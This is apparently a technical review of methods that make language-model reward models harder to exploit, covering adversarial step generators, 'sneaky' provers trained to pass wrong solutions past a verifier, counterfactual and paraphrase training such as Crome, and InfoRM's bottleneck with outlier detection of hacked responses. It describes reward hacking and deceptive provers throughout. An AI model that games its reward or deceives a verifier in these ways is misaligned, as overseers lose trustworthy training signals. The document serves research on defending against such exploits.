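A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one against a generator that rewrites correct steps from the reference solutions in MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The process reward model receives +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for an incorrect one.

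The generator is an adversary, like Adv-RM's, but a program decides whether the step is bad, rather than a second reward model. To rule out nonsense, the program first checks that the new step is between half and twice the length of the old one, with at most 35% of the text edited and a similarity score between 0.5 and 0.9. To make sure the label is correct, it then compares the two steps algebraically and numerically and looks for faults such as division by zero or inconsistent units.

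The generator's errors changed during training, as in one problem about a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps the generator miscounted the odd faces, and after 1,000 it doubled every number instead of only the odd ones. After 3,000 steps it calculated the correct probability for each case (2/6 and 1/6) but took their plain average, 1/4, instead of weighting them by 1/3 and 2/3 to get 2/9.

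To keep the process reward model from forgetting old errors, Juneja and colleagues mixed steps from earlier versions of the generator with new ones. Correct steps made up the other half of the data. They then had the process reward model choose among up to five candidates for each step as language models solved problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest competing process reward model, but the unweighted average of their listed benchmark scores gives a gain of about 2.3. They also used their process reward model as the reward for GRPO training of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on a test set from MATH reached 86.8%, compared with 83.0% for the competing model and 80.0% for a reward based on the final answer alone.

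These results show that the training signal is useful. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, because Juneja and colleagues did not report whether accuracy declined under longer optimization. Enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the process reward model. Juneja and colleagues suspect that a larger generator produces a wider range of errors.

### Models trained to deceive

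A developer can also train a model to write entire wrong solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained "sneaky" provers to write incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems that a verifier would accept. Helpful provers learned to write correct solutions that it would accept. The verifier learned to distinguish the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, and known answers determined which were which.

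They mainly studied whether people can check a model's work, and found that training for checkable solutions conflicted with training for correct ones. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports stable training without this loss of correctness when one model solves the problem and another translates the solution into checkable form. That change affects the helpful prover, which corresponds to the policy. The sneaky prover is the useful part for training a reward model, but only on tasks where a rule can check the answer.

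### Why easy negatives may still help

A reward model trained with responses to other prompts as negatives came closest to Adv-RM in Bukharin and colleagues' policy-training experiment with human preference data. This is unexpected under the gradient argument, because such responses succeeded on 0% of 128 prompts, under both criteria, when used as attacks on the ordinary reward model in the gold-model experiment.

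The puzzle may arise partly because the two results come from different experiments. The 0% figure is for a reward model trained on a gold model's labels, while the strong result is for reward models trained on human labels, for which Bukharin and colleagues did not report an attack rate. The sample is also small, and 0 successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. At 2%, the many thousands of pairs that the method adds would include a useful number of hard negatives.

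Some margins can also be small when the success rate is zero. A pair with a margin of 1 counts as a failed attack but still has a weight of 0.27. In Liu, Xiong and colleagues' data, about a third of the new pairs remained after a filter meant to remove the easy ones, although some of these were ties.

Another possible explanation is that the reward model is retrained from scratch. All pairs have similar weights at the start, so easy pairs could influence which features the network relies on before they stop affecting training. Results from Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, are consistent with this. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy, had a base preference model pick the best and the worst, and trained a new reward model on these pairs together with human ones. These pairs are the easiest of all for the base model, yet adding them raised accuracy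 on held-out human preferences by up to 2.3 points, compared with about 1 point for doubling the human data.

However, the off-topic pairs most plausibly work by changing which features predict the winner, so the model relies less on length and stock phrases, which policies commonly exploit. They probably teach it little about off-topic text itself, which it already scores low. The much shorter best-of-64 responses support this explanation, and so does the small effect of removing the ties, since the off-topic pairs alone balance these features.

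An experiment that matched off-topic responses to the on-topic one in length and format would settle the question, but no one seems to have run it. If balancing is the mechanism, matched responses should help less than unmatched ones, because length and format would no longer vary within a pair. Liu, Xiong and colleagues proposed such matching as future work and expected it to help.

### Negatives that are too easy

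Fixed negatives tend to become too easy as the reward model improves. Juneja and colleagues compared their adversarially trained model with a baseline labeled "Hard Neg.", which appears to use negatives that did not adapt to the model. Averaged over the five math benchmarks, the baseline scored 3.3 points lower with one solver and 5.6 points lower with another. This is at most suggestive, because the two methods probably differed in other ways too.

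Some easy pairs are worth keeping. According to *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025), which covers image models that learn from similar and dissimilar pairs, too many hard negatives can teach a model to separate subtle variations that don't matter, while easy negatives keep training stable. These effects may also help explain why adding too many adversarial pairs made Adv-RM's policies worse.

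### Negatives that are not worse

A model told to make a mistake may still answer correctly. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), one model earns a reward for wrong math answers with hidden errors and another for diagnosing those errors. The design has to account for the first model giving correct answers early in training.

Cooper's safeguard against this is weaker than it seems. Hong and colleagues accept a rewritten solution as a negative if the rule-based checker marks it wrong, and they justify this by the checker's high precision. But that precision covers only the answers the checker marks correct, of which 345 out of 360 were correct. In the same test, the checker marked 204 of the 549 correct answers (37%) as wrong, usually because it could not extract the answer from an unfamiliar format. A rewrite whose answer is still correct could therefore be accepted as a negative. This probably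 happens to fewer than 37% of such rewrites, because they start from solutions whose format the checker recognized.

The rule for off-topic responses has a similar gap, because it assumes that the response that annotators rejected is still an acceptable answer to its prompt. If the prompt asks how to make a weapon and the rejected response explains how, the rule ranks that response above an unrelated recipe. Accuracy on safety prompts still rose, so any damage was smaller than the benefit, at least on that benchmark.

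Filtering for difficulty makes wrong labels more common, because the filter keeps pairs whose labels conflict with the reward model's ranking, and a wrong label conflicts with a correct ranking. Researchers who train search engines face the same trade-off. According to *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), methods that look for hard negatives often return either trivial ones or passages that are actually relevant.

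West-of-N does the opposite and selects the pairs whose labels the base model is most confident about. If the base model's preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, Pace and colleagues prove that the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for large samples, which is 80% when ε is 0.1. But the guarantee fails when the base model makes large errors, and those are the errors that policies exploit. If the base model badly overrates flattery, the most flattering response may become the preferred one, and the new reward model will learn the same error.

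### Learning the generator's style

If one model writes all the flawed responses and another writes all the good ones, the reward model can learn to separate them by style instead of by the flaw. Cooper is vulnerable to this because the assistant model writes every negative and the policy writes every positive. A reward model that had learned only to recognize the assistant's writing would do well on these pairs but give the policy no useful signal.

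The best evidence that reward models respond differently to planted errors than to natural ones comes from Malik and colleagues. For the factual part of RewardBench 2, they collected ordinary responses and responses from models told to make subtle factual errors, then had GPT-4o sort all of them by accuracy. Reward models scored lowest when all the wrong answers were ordinary ones, and Malik and colleagues concluded that reward models are good at spotting planted errors. The instruction may leave a trace in the writing, or the planted errors may be more obvious. Either way, accuracy on planted errors overstates how well a reward model catches the errors a policy makes by itself.

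Some designs try to remove the trace. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prompts a language model for plausible reasoning towards each wrong option of a multiple-choice question, in the same format as the correct reasoning. Juneja and colleagues' limits on editing have a similar effect, since most of each flawed step is the original text. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates synthetic pairs as points in a language model's internal representation space instead of as text. It reports better results than training on synthetic text, with much less computation, but a person can't read these negatives to check that they are worse.

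Even when the style matches, the negatives are limited to errors the generator can produce. Juneja and colleagues' process reward model repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, the solver used the alternating series test on a series whose signs do not alternate from each term to the next. They suspect that the generator, also an 8-billion-parameter model, was bad at producing such errors, so few appeared in the process reward model's training data.

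Training on planted mistakes may not be enough even if they cover every mistake a model makes naturally. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained language models to correct planted mistakes in multiplication problems. The planted mistakes included nearly all of the 100 natural mistakes the researchers checked, but the models still did not learn to correct themselves. Those models were writing solutions rather than scoring them, so a reward model might generalize better.

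## Counterfactual pairs that separate quality from surface features

A planted error teaches a reward model that one particular change makes an answer worse, but not which changes to ignore. Many exploits rely on differences that should not affect the score, such as extra length or bold type. Counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ, as nearly as possible, in only one property, can teach the model both which changes matter and which to ignore. The better response is labeled as preferred if the property is part of quality, and the pair is labeled a tie otherwise.

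To build counterfactual pairs that separate quality from surface features, someone has to decide which properties are part of quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, presents the most explicit attempt to do this, a training method called Crome.

### Causal and spurious features

Crome starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A question Q and the writer's habits lead to an answer A, which has two kinds of attributes. Causal attributes, written C(A), such as factual accuracy and relevance, determine how good the answer is. Spurious attributes, such as length or politeness, often accompany good answers without making them better. If careful writers also tend to use bullet points, annotators will prefer many answers with bullet points. A reward model trained on those preferences can't separate the effect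 of the care from the effect of the bullet points.

The graph has no arrow from spurious attributes to quality. In symbols,

R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

where R* is the true reward. Two answers to the same question with the same causal attributes are therefore equally good, however much they differ otherwise. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that f would stay the same if other people wrote and judged the answers, while the link between length and preference, for example, might change.

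This assumption is plausible but hard to apply, because an attribute can be causal for one question and spurious for another. Format often matters little, for example, but it affects quality when the user asks for a table. Crome uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to decide which attributes are causal for each question. Nobody has to list the spurious attributes, which may be numerous and unknown.

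### One preference pair in Crome

The original data are about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In the example Srivastava and colleagues give, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers give a table with greenhouse gas emissions and land use changes. The preferred answer explains that the gases trap heat and adds that climate change has other causes. The rejected one leaves this out and refers to a "Table 1" that does not exist.

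1. Gemini names five attributes that matter for the question and weights them: accuracy 0.30, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.20, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.10. For each attribute it lists what would raise or lower it in an answer.
2. Gemini degrades the preferred answer on one attribute at a time and upgrades the rejected answer in the same way. In the version with degraded accuracy, greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. An original answer beats its degraded version and loses to its upgraded version.
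3. A language model checks that each edit changed the intended attribute and nothing else. In the example, nine of the ten edits passed, and the upgrade in conciseness failed.
4. Crome takes two answers to the same question, original or edited, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the new question were how to poach an egg, neither table about global warming would answer it, so the remaining differences between them should not matter.
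5. An ordinary reward model, trained only on the original data, predicts a preference for every new pair. Crome keeps a pair only if the predicted probability differs from the target by more than 0.2.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues used the same filter for RRM, the method that adds responses to other prompts. The target for a tie is 0.5, so a pair stays only if the ordinary model scores one answer at least 0.85 points above the other. In the remaining ties, the ordinary model clearly prefers one of two useless answers, which suggests that it relies on something spurious.

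Crome generates about ten edited pairs and one tie for every original pair. After checking and filtering, the whole training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original data, so fewer than a quarter of the generated pairs remain. The loss is

L = Σ −log σ(m) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(g) + log σ(−g)]

where σ is the logistic function. The first sum covers the original and edited pairs, and m is the margin between the better and the worse answer. The second sum covers the ties, and g is the gap between the two scores. A tie costs least, 0.69, when the gap is zero, and 1.13 when the gap is 2. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign before the ties, which would reward large gaps and must be a misprint.)

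### Crome's results

The table shows the preference accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models trained from Gemma-2-9B-it, in percent. The RewardBench figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
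| reWordBench, average | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |

Srivastava and colleagues also trained models that compare two answers directly, and repeated both versions with two smaller base models. Crome had the highest RewardBench average in all six combinations, leading RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points. When the 9-billion-parameter model compared answers directly, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench and 8.0 on reWordBench.

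Most of the gain is in safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, Crome scored below RRM in three of the six combinations. This is a little disappointing, since learning to separate content from style ought to help there. The safety gain may also come partly from Gemini's knowledge of harmful requests. The prompt that Srivastava and colleagues print for degrading answers is labeled "Non-Safety", which suggests that safety questions had their own prompt.

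Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with OpenAI models, and their numbers are not comparable with the original ones. The comparing version beat RRM by 8.0 points on altered pairs, but it already led by 5.3 points on unaltered pairs. Only about 2.7 points of its lead came from losing less accuracy when the wording changed.

In the best-of-n test, Gemma-2-9B-it wrote n answers to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, each reward model chose one, and GPT-4 compared the choices. At n = 4, Crome's choice won 28% of the comparisons with the ordinary model's choice and lost 14%. At n = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Srivastava and colleagues present the growing win rate as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features, but it grew because the share of ties fell from 58% to 33%. Among the comparisons with a winner, Crome won 67% at both values of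 n, and its advantage over RRM was just as flat. If Crome mainly resisted exploits that appear under stronger selection, its share of the comparisons with a winner should have risen with n.

Results on harmful prompts are more informative about exploitation. WildGuardTest contains harmful and harmless prompts, and a classifier judges the answers. With the ordinary reward model, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from 32.8% at n = 2 to 42.1% at n = 32, so stronger selection made the answers worse. With RRM it rose from 32.5% to 41.7%, and with Crome from 32.2% to 39.4%. The increase with Crome was about a quarter smaller than with the ordinary reward model. With all three, about 6% of harmless prompts were refused at n = 32.

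Best-of-32 sampling produces only 2.5 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether Crome would delay the fall in gold reward during a long training run.

### Training for consistency under paraphrase

Wu and colleagues tried something simpler in the paper that introduced reWordBench. They made no list of causal attributes and assumed only that a paraphrase of an answer is as good as the answer. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contain ratings of single responses rather than comparisons, so they trained the reward model to predict a rating s. Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased each response y into ỹ, and the loss for a response was

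(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10. Suppose the rating is 4, and the model scores the response 3.9 and its paraphrase 3.1. The loss is 0.01 + 10 × 0.64, or 6.41. A model that scores both at 3.4 has a loss of only 0.36, although it is further from the rating. With so large an α, training gives up some accuracy in return for consistency.

To check that the consistency term mattered and not just the additional text, Wu and colleagues trained a third model on the paraphrases as ordinary extra data with the same ratings. The three models had the following accuracies on Chat Hard.

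| Training | Unaltered pairs (%) | Altered pairs (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 |
| Consistency term | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |

The consistency term cut the accuracy drop from unaltered to altered pairs by about half. More than half of that improvement, 4.2 points, comes from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs, and the other 3.6 points are a real gain on the altered ones. Accuracy on altered pairs rose by 4.3 points in ordinary chat and 3.2 in reasoning, but fell by 2.2 in safety. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to the lack of explicit safety examples in HelpSteer2, but that dataset also has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples, and reasoning improved.

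Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 64 responses and to select responses for fine-tuning a policy. In the most favorable setting, outputs obtained with the consistency-trained reward model won 59% of comparisons against outputs obtained with the ordinary one. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so the new reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. Controlling for length did not change the result, but they did not use human judges.

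Paraphrases usually have about the same length and layout as the original, so this loss does little to directly reduce a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Rewording may also alter the content, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that a paraphraser's changes may not resemble those a policy makes.

The Crome paper compares several kinds of ties, including paraphrases, ties on unrelated questions, and ties that rewrite the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style. Every kind beat training on edited pairs without ties. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average, while ties with matched content gave the best reWordBench average, 12.5 points above RRM.

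### Edits that change more than one attribute

Crome's printed example shows how hard it is to edit one attribute alone. To make the preferred answer less clear, Gemini deleted the sentence saying that greenhouse gases trap heat. Gemini had listed such explanations under both completeness and clarity, although its instructions asked for mutually exclusive attributes. It also deleted a claim that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, which is usually false because forests are darker than the fields that replace them. The edited answer was therefore less complete and more accurate than the original, but it passed the check as a pure loss of clarity.

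*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores, demonstrates such side effects. The experimenters altered a set of texts so that those starting with a vowel contained more typos. One of these texts scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The model then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel makes no difference.

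Each of Crome's edited pairs contains one edited and one unedited answer, so these pairs are open to the same error. Crome is partly protected because the edited answer wins when Gemini upgrades it and loses when Gemini degrades it. Traces of Gemini's style therefore appear in both winning and losing answers, unlike in Cooper, where the assistant model writes all the negatives. The protection weakens if the filter removes more upgraded pairs than degraded ones, or the reverse.

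Crome's main remedy for surface features that change along with quality is to train on ties. For example, making an answer more complete may also make it longer. Crome puts the short and long versions under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward length alone.

Whether this lesson carries over to relevant answers depends on what the network learns. If its score is a sum,

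score = quality for this question + b × length

then quality is zero for both answers on an unrelated question, and only b = 0 gives a tie. But the network could also learn

score = relevance × (quality + b × length)

In that case every irrelevant answer scores zero and b can take any value, so a policy could still raise its score by writing long answers to the user's question. Srivastava and colleagues' description of the ties fits the second formula, since they write that bullet points should earn reward "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". But the ties improve accuracy on altered pairs, so the network probably learns something between the two formulas.

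Srivastava and colleagues prove that a model trained on edited pairs recovers the true reward with an error that depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that editing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, so the spurious attributes are the same within each pair. But edits do change spurious attributes, which is why the researchers added the ties. The theorem therefore describes an ideal version of Crome that would not need the ties, and it does not settle the matter.

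### Dependence on the model that names the attributes

To see how much Crome depends on Gemini, Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B-it, a weaker open model, name the attributes and write the edits instead. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The researchers emphasize that Crome still led, and suggest that its strength may come from the causal method and not only from the language model's knowledge. But at least half of the lead disappeared on both benchmarks.

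The comparison with RRM is also uneven, because RRM only recombines existing responses, without help from a language model. A better test of the causal design would compare it with training on the same number of ordinary preference pairs labeled or written by Gemini, but the experiments include no such baseline.

In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues describe the attributes more carefully, as ones that "are (or the oracle deems to be) causally relevant", where the oracle is the language model. This matters for exploitation because, if the language model and the annotators both mistake a warm tone for quality, Crome will produce pairs in which the warmer answer is preferred, and the reward model will learn the bias more firmly than it would have from the original data.

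### Qualities that nobody edits

A list of attributes can also be too short. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied this problem in text classifiers before researchers applied counterfactual pairs to reward models in this way. In the datasets they examined, people had edited each example as little as possible to reverse its label. A classifier might have to decide whether a sentence follows from a description of two children eating a pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. A classifier trained on many such edits may learn to compare the verbs and overlook a change from "two" to "three".

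Joshi and He explained the effect with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has real features, whose link to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features, whose link breaks down in the test data. Every feature is normally distributed with variance 1. The real features have mean yμ_r and the spurious features have mean yμ_s, where μ_r and μ_s are vectors of length 1. The classifier predicts y as a weighted sum of the features, fitted by least squares.

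Without edited examples, the classifier can't distinguish real features from spurious ones, and it gives them weights of μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. The ideal weights are μ_r/2 and zero.

Suppose we now add a copy of every example with the real features shifted to the average of the opposite class and the label reversed. The spurious features stay the same, so each of their values appears once with each label. They no longer predict the label, so their weights fall to zero and the classifier becomes the ideal one. This works without anyone knowing what the spurious features are, which is the method's appeal and the hope behind Crome.

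But if the editors change only some of the real features, the unedited ones also appear once with each label, so the classifier's weights on them fall to zero, as they do for spurious features.

Let k be the share of the real signal that the editors change, measured as the squared length of the edited part of μ_r. Joshi and He measured error as the average squared difference between a classifier's predictions and the ideal classifier's. It is 1/6, or about 0.17, without edited examples. With partial edits it is

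(1 − k) / (2 (1 + k))

which is 0.27 for k = 0.3, 0.17 for k = 0.5 and 0.09 for k = 0.7. Editing therefore does harm when it covers less than half of the real signal. Joshi and He put the threshold higher, at 0.767, but their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited features in the test data, which exists because both follow the label. Including it gives the formula above. Their main conclusion holds either way.

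They then tested real classifiers, each trained on 1,400 examples with one type of edit. A classifier trained on inserted words was 79.3% accurate on that type of edit but 55.0% accurate on negations, where a classifier trained on ordinary examples was 69.3% accurate. Adding more types of edits without adding examples improved accuracy on a different dataset. The edits also strengthened the existing shortcut of treating negation words as a sign of contradiction, because editors often used those words to create contradictions. On a test built to counter this shortcut, accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary training.

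#### Whether Crome avoids the problem

Preference pairs behave differently from labeled examples. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, the margin between two answers depends only on how their features differ. A quality that Gemini doesn't edit is the same in both answers and cancels out, so Crome's edited pairs provide no evidence against it, and the effect in Joshi and He's model does not occur. For the same reason, the edited pairs provide no direct evidence against spurious features, which helps explain why Crome without ties did worse than every version with them.

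Crome's ties may bring the problem back by teaching a reward model to undervalue qualities that Gemini did not name. When Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question, it labels every difference between them as irrelevant, including real qualities that do not depend on the question, such as correct arithmetic or freedom from contradictions. The edited pairs counteract this for the five attributes that Gemini names, but only the original preference pairs, about 29% of the training data, support any other quality.

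The design reduces this risk by having Gemini choose new attributes for each question, which gives far more variety than one type of edit, and by keeping the original pairs in the training set. In one of Joshi and He's experiments, classifiers trained on 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edited, did not generally do worse than ordinary classifiers on other types of edits. Crome's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was also within a point of the other models' in the table, so any general loss was small.

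An average over all pairs could still hide a loss in one quality. A direct test would leave one quality, such as accuracy, out of the editing and measure how well the reward model ranks pairs that differ only in accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues did not report such a test.

#### Later methods

Recent work mostly measures which surface features a given reward model already relies on. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in each pair to neutralize its formatting, verbosity or tone while keeping the content, then measures how far its score margin over the rejected answer moves and whether it turns negative. If the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected one 2, and the neutral version of the preferred answer 1.5, the margin falls from 1 to −0.5, which shows that the reward model's correct ranking depended on surface features. DynaCF gives a pair without a valid rewrite a sensitivity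 of zero, which makes it indistinguishable from a stable pair.

*BiasReducer* (2026) works with seven named attributes and addresses the problem that RATE exposed. It separately estimates the changes that rewriting causes regardless of the attribute, so that they don't distort the estimate for any one attribute. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences, rather than starting from a fixed list of attributes. It checks the explanations with counterfactual edits and builds training data to counter the biases it finds.

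These methods can uncover spurious features that Crome's ties miss. They will not find Joshi and He's problem, in which the reward model has learned to ignore a real quality, because they search for features that the model relies on too much.

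## Constraining the reward model's internal representation

Counterfactual pairs work only if a person or language model can identify which properties make an answer better. Other methods keep the preference pairs unchanged and change the network that turns text into a score. Before scoring a response, the network computes hidden states, long lists of numbers that encode much more about the response than its quality. A reward model can learn to rely on surface features encoded in them, which a policy can then exploit. If training limits what the hidden states encode, or how the score uses them, developers might not need to list those features in advance.

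### The information bottleneck

The best-known method of this kind relies on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the annotator's choice between two responses and S be anything computed from their text. The mutual information is

I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the choice, in bits, and H(Y | S) is the uncertainty left over once we have S. If annotators choose the first and the second response equally often, H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time and S records only which one is longer. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so S carries 0.28 bits about the preference. If S instead records whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet, it presumably carries none.

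An information bottleneck is a code S that keeps what predicts Y and discards the rest of the text X. It maximizes

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The second term is the information that the code holds about the text beyond what the preference accounts for, and β sets its price. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy.)

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so practical versions replace them with bounds that a network can be trained on:

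1. Because the code depends only on the text, I(X; S | Y) is never larger than I(X; S), the total information the code holds about the text. The bound charges for the total.
2. I(X; S) is the average KL divergence between the code's distribution for one text and its distribution over all texts. The distribution over all texts is unknown, but putting any fixed distribution in its place can only raise the average. The usual choice is a standard normal distribution.
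3. I(S; Y) depends on the true probability of each preference given the code. A trained predictor's average log-probability, plus a constant, can only understate it.

The result is a lower bound on the original objective, so raising it raises the objective's guaranteed minimum. But as a side effect of step 1, the trainable version penalizes everything in the code, including the part that predicts preferences.

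### InfoRM's loss

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied this idea to reward models. They replace the final layer of a language model with one that outputs 128 means μ and 128 spreads σ for each response. The code for the response is

s = μ + σ × ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. A small network g then turns the 128 numbers into a score. The hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, so the code is 32 times smaller, and noisy as well.

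For a pair with better response y⁺ and worse response y⁻, the loss is

−log P(y⁺ over y⁻) + β [K(y⁺) + K(y⁻)]

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with P calculated from the difference between g(s⁺) and g(s⁻). Because of the noise, the network can make P reliably high only by placing the two codes further apart than the noise typically moves them.

K is the KL divergence between the code's distribution and the standard normal. It has a simple formula, summed over the 128 numbers:

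K = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A number in the representation with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and has a KL penalty of zero. The penalty is 0.5 nats for a mean of 1 with a spread of 1, and 2.32 nats for a mean of 2 with a spread of 0.5. With β at 0.1, a penalty of 2.32 nats adds 0.23 to the loss, or 0.46 if both responses use the number that way. A reward model that can't tell two responses apart has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69, so a feature that adds 0.46 has to remove about two thirds of that loss to be worth keeping. Features that help with only a few training pairs tend not to reduce the loss enough.

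Miao and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data in terms of how much information the code holds about the text. The theorem assumes the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. A policy moves away from that distribution as it trains, so the theorem doesn't cover the responses that matter most for exploitation.

### InfoRM in policy training

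In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, Miao and colleagues trained proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them with PPO. They ran the experiment with the gold model's labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed. With the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score kept climbing, and the reversed labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with either set of labels.

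A KL penalty helped the ordinary reward model up to a coefficient of 0.001 and then began to hurt. InfoRM without the penalty did better than the ordinary model at every coefficient tested. It also continued to perform well when the policy was trained on prompts from a different dataset, where the ordinary model got much worse.

They then used Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless preferences, for which no gold model exists, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. When the ordinary reward model was used with its best KL penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. InfoRM's advantage over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, was smaller, and on one set of general prompts (AlpacaFarm) it won 30.3% and lost 29.2%. Adding the bottleneck to WARM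 gave a better policy than WARM alone, so the two methods seem to fix partly different problems.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the same group repeated the comparison on four other base models, training on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties.

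| Base model | Ordinary, helpful prompts | Ordinary, harmless prompts | Ordinary with KL penalty, helpful prompts | Ordinary with KL penalty, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5–13.9 | 63.6–7.6 | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5–8.6 | 68.6–9.5 | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1–13.4 | 69.7–5.9 | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5–20.1 | 69.2–6.5 | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 |

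InfoRM easily beat the unpenalized reward model in every comparison. On harmlessness prompts, however, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM, and better with Qwen. The penalized model also beat InfoRM on a separate set of safety prompts, with both Qwen and Llama 3. Miao and colleagues describe the remaining problem on these prompts as residual hacking. Their curves show InfoRM's win rate on them declining late in training, although it stayed stable on helpfulness prompts.

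GPT-4 was the only judge in these experiments. The InfoRM policies wrote shorter answers than the ordinary policies did, so a bias toward long answers can't explain their wins.

The win rate was highest at β = 0.1. At lower values, which compress less, the signs of hacking came back late in training. Miao and colleagues advise against raising β much above 0.1, because heavier compression might also remove information about quality. A code of 128 numbers worked better than shorter ones.

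### Exploits as outliers

The compressed code can also be used to monitor the policy. Miao and colleagues noticed that responses they considered hacked lay far from the starting policy's responses in the code, while the trained policy's ordinary responses did not. To compute their first statistic, they grouped the trained policy's responses into clusters, measured how far each cluster's center lay from the nearest response by the starting policy, and added up the distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the statistic jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

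The 2025 paper replaces this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

where m is the average code of the starting policy's responses and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula measures each deviation against how much the starting policy usually varies in that direction. Suppose one number in the code has a standard deviation of 1, another has 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. A response that is 0.5 away from the average in both has an ordinary distance of 0.71 but a Mahalanobis distance of about 5, nearly all of it from the number that seldom varies. When Miao and colleagues tried ordinary distance and cosine distance instead, the hacked and normal responses overlapped.

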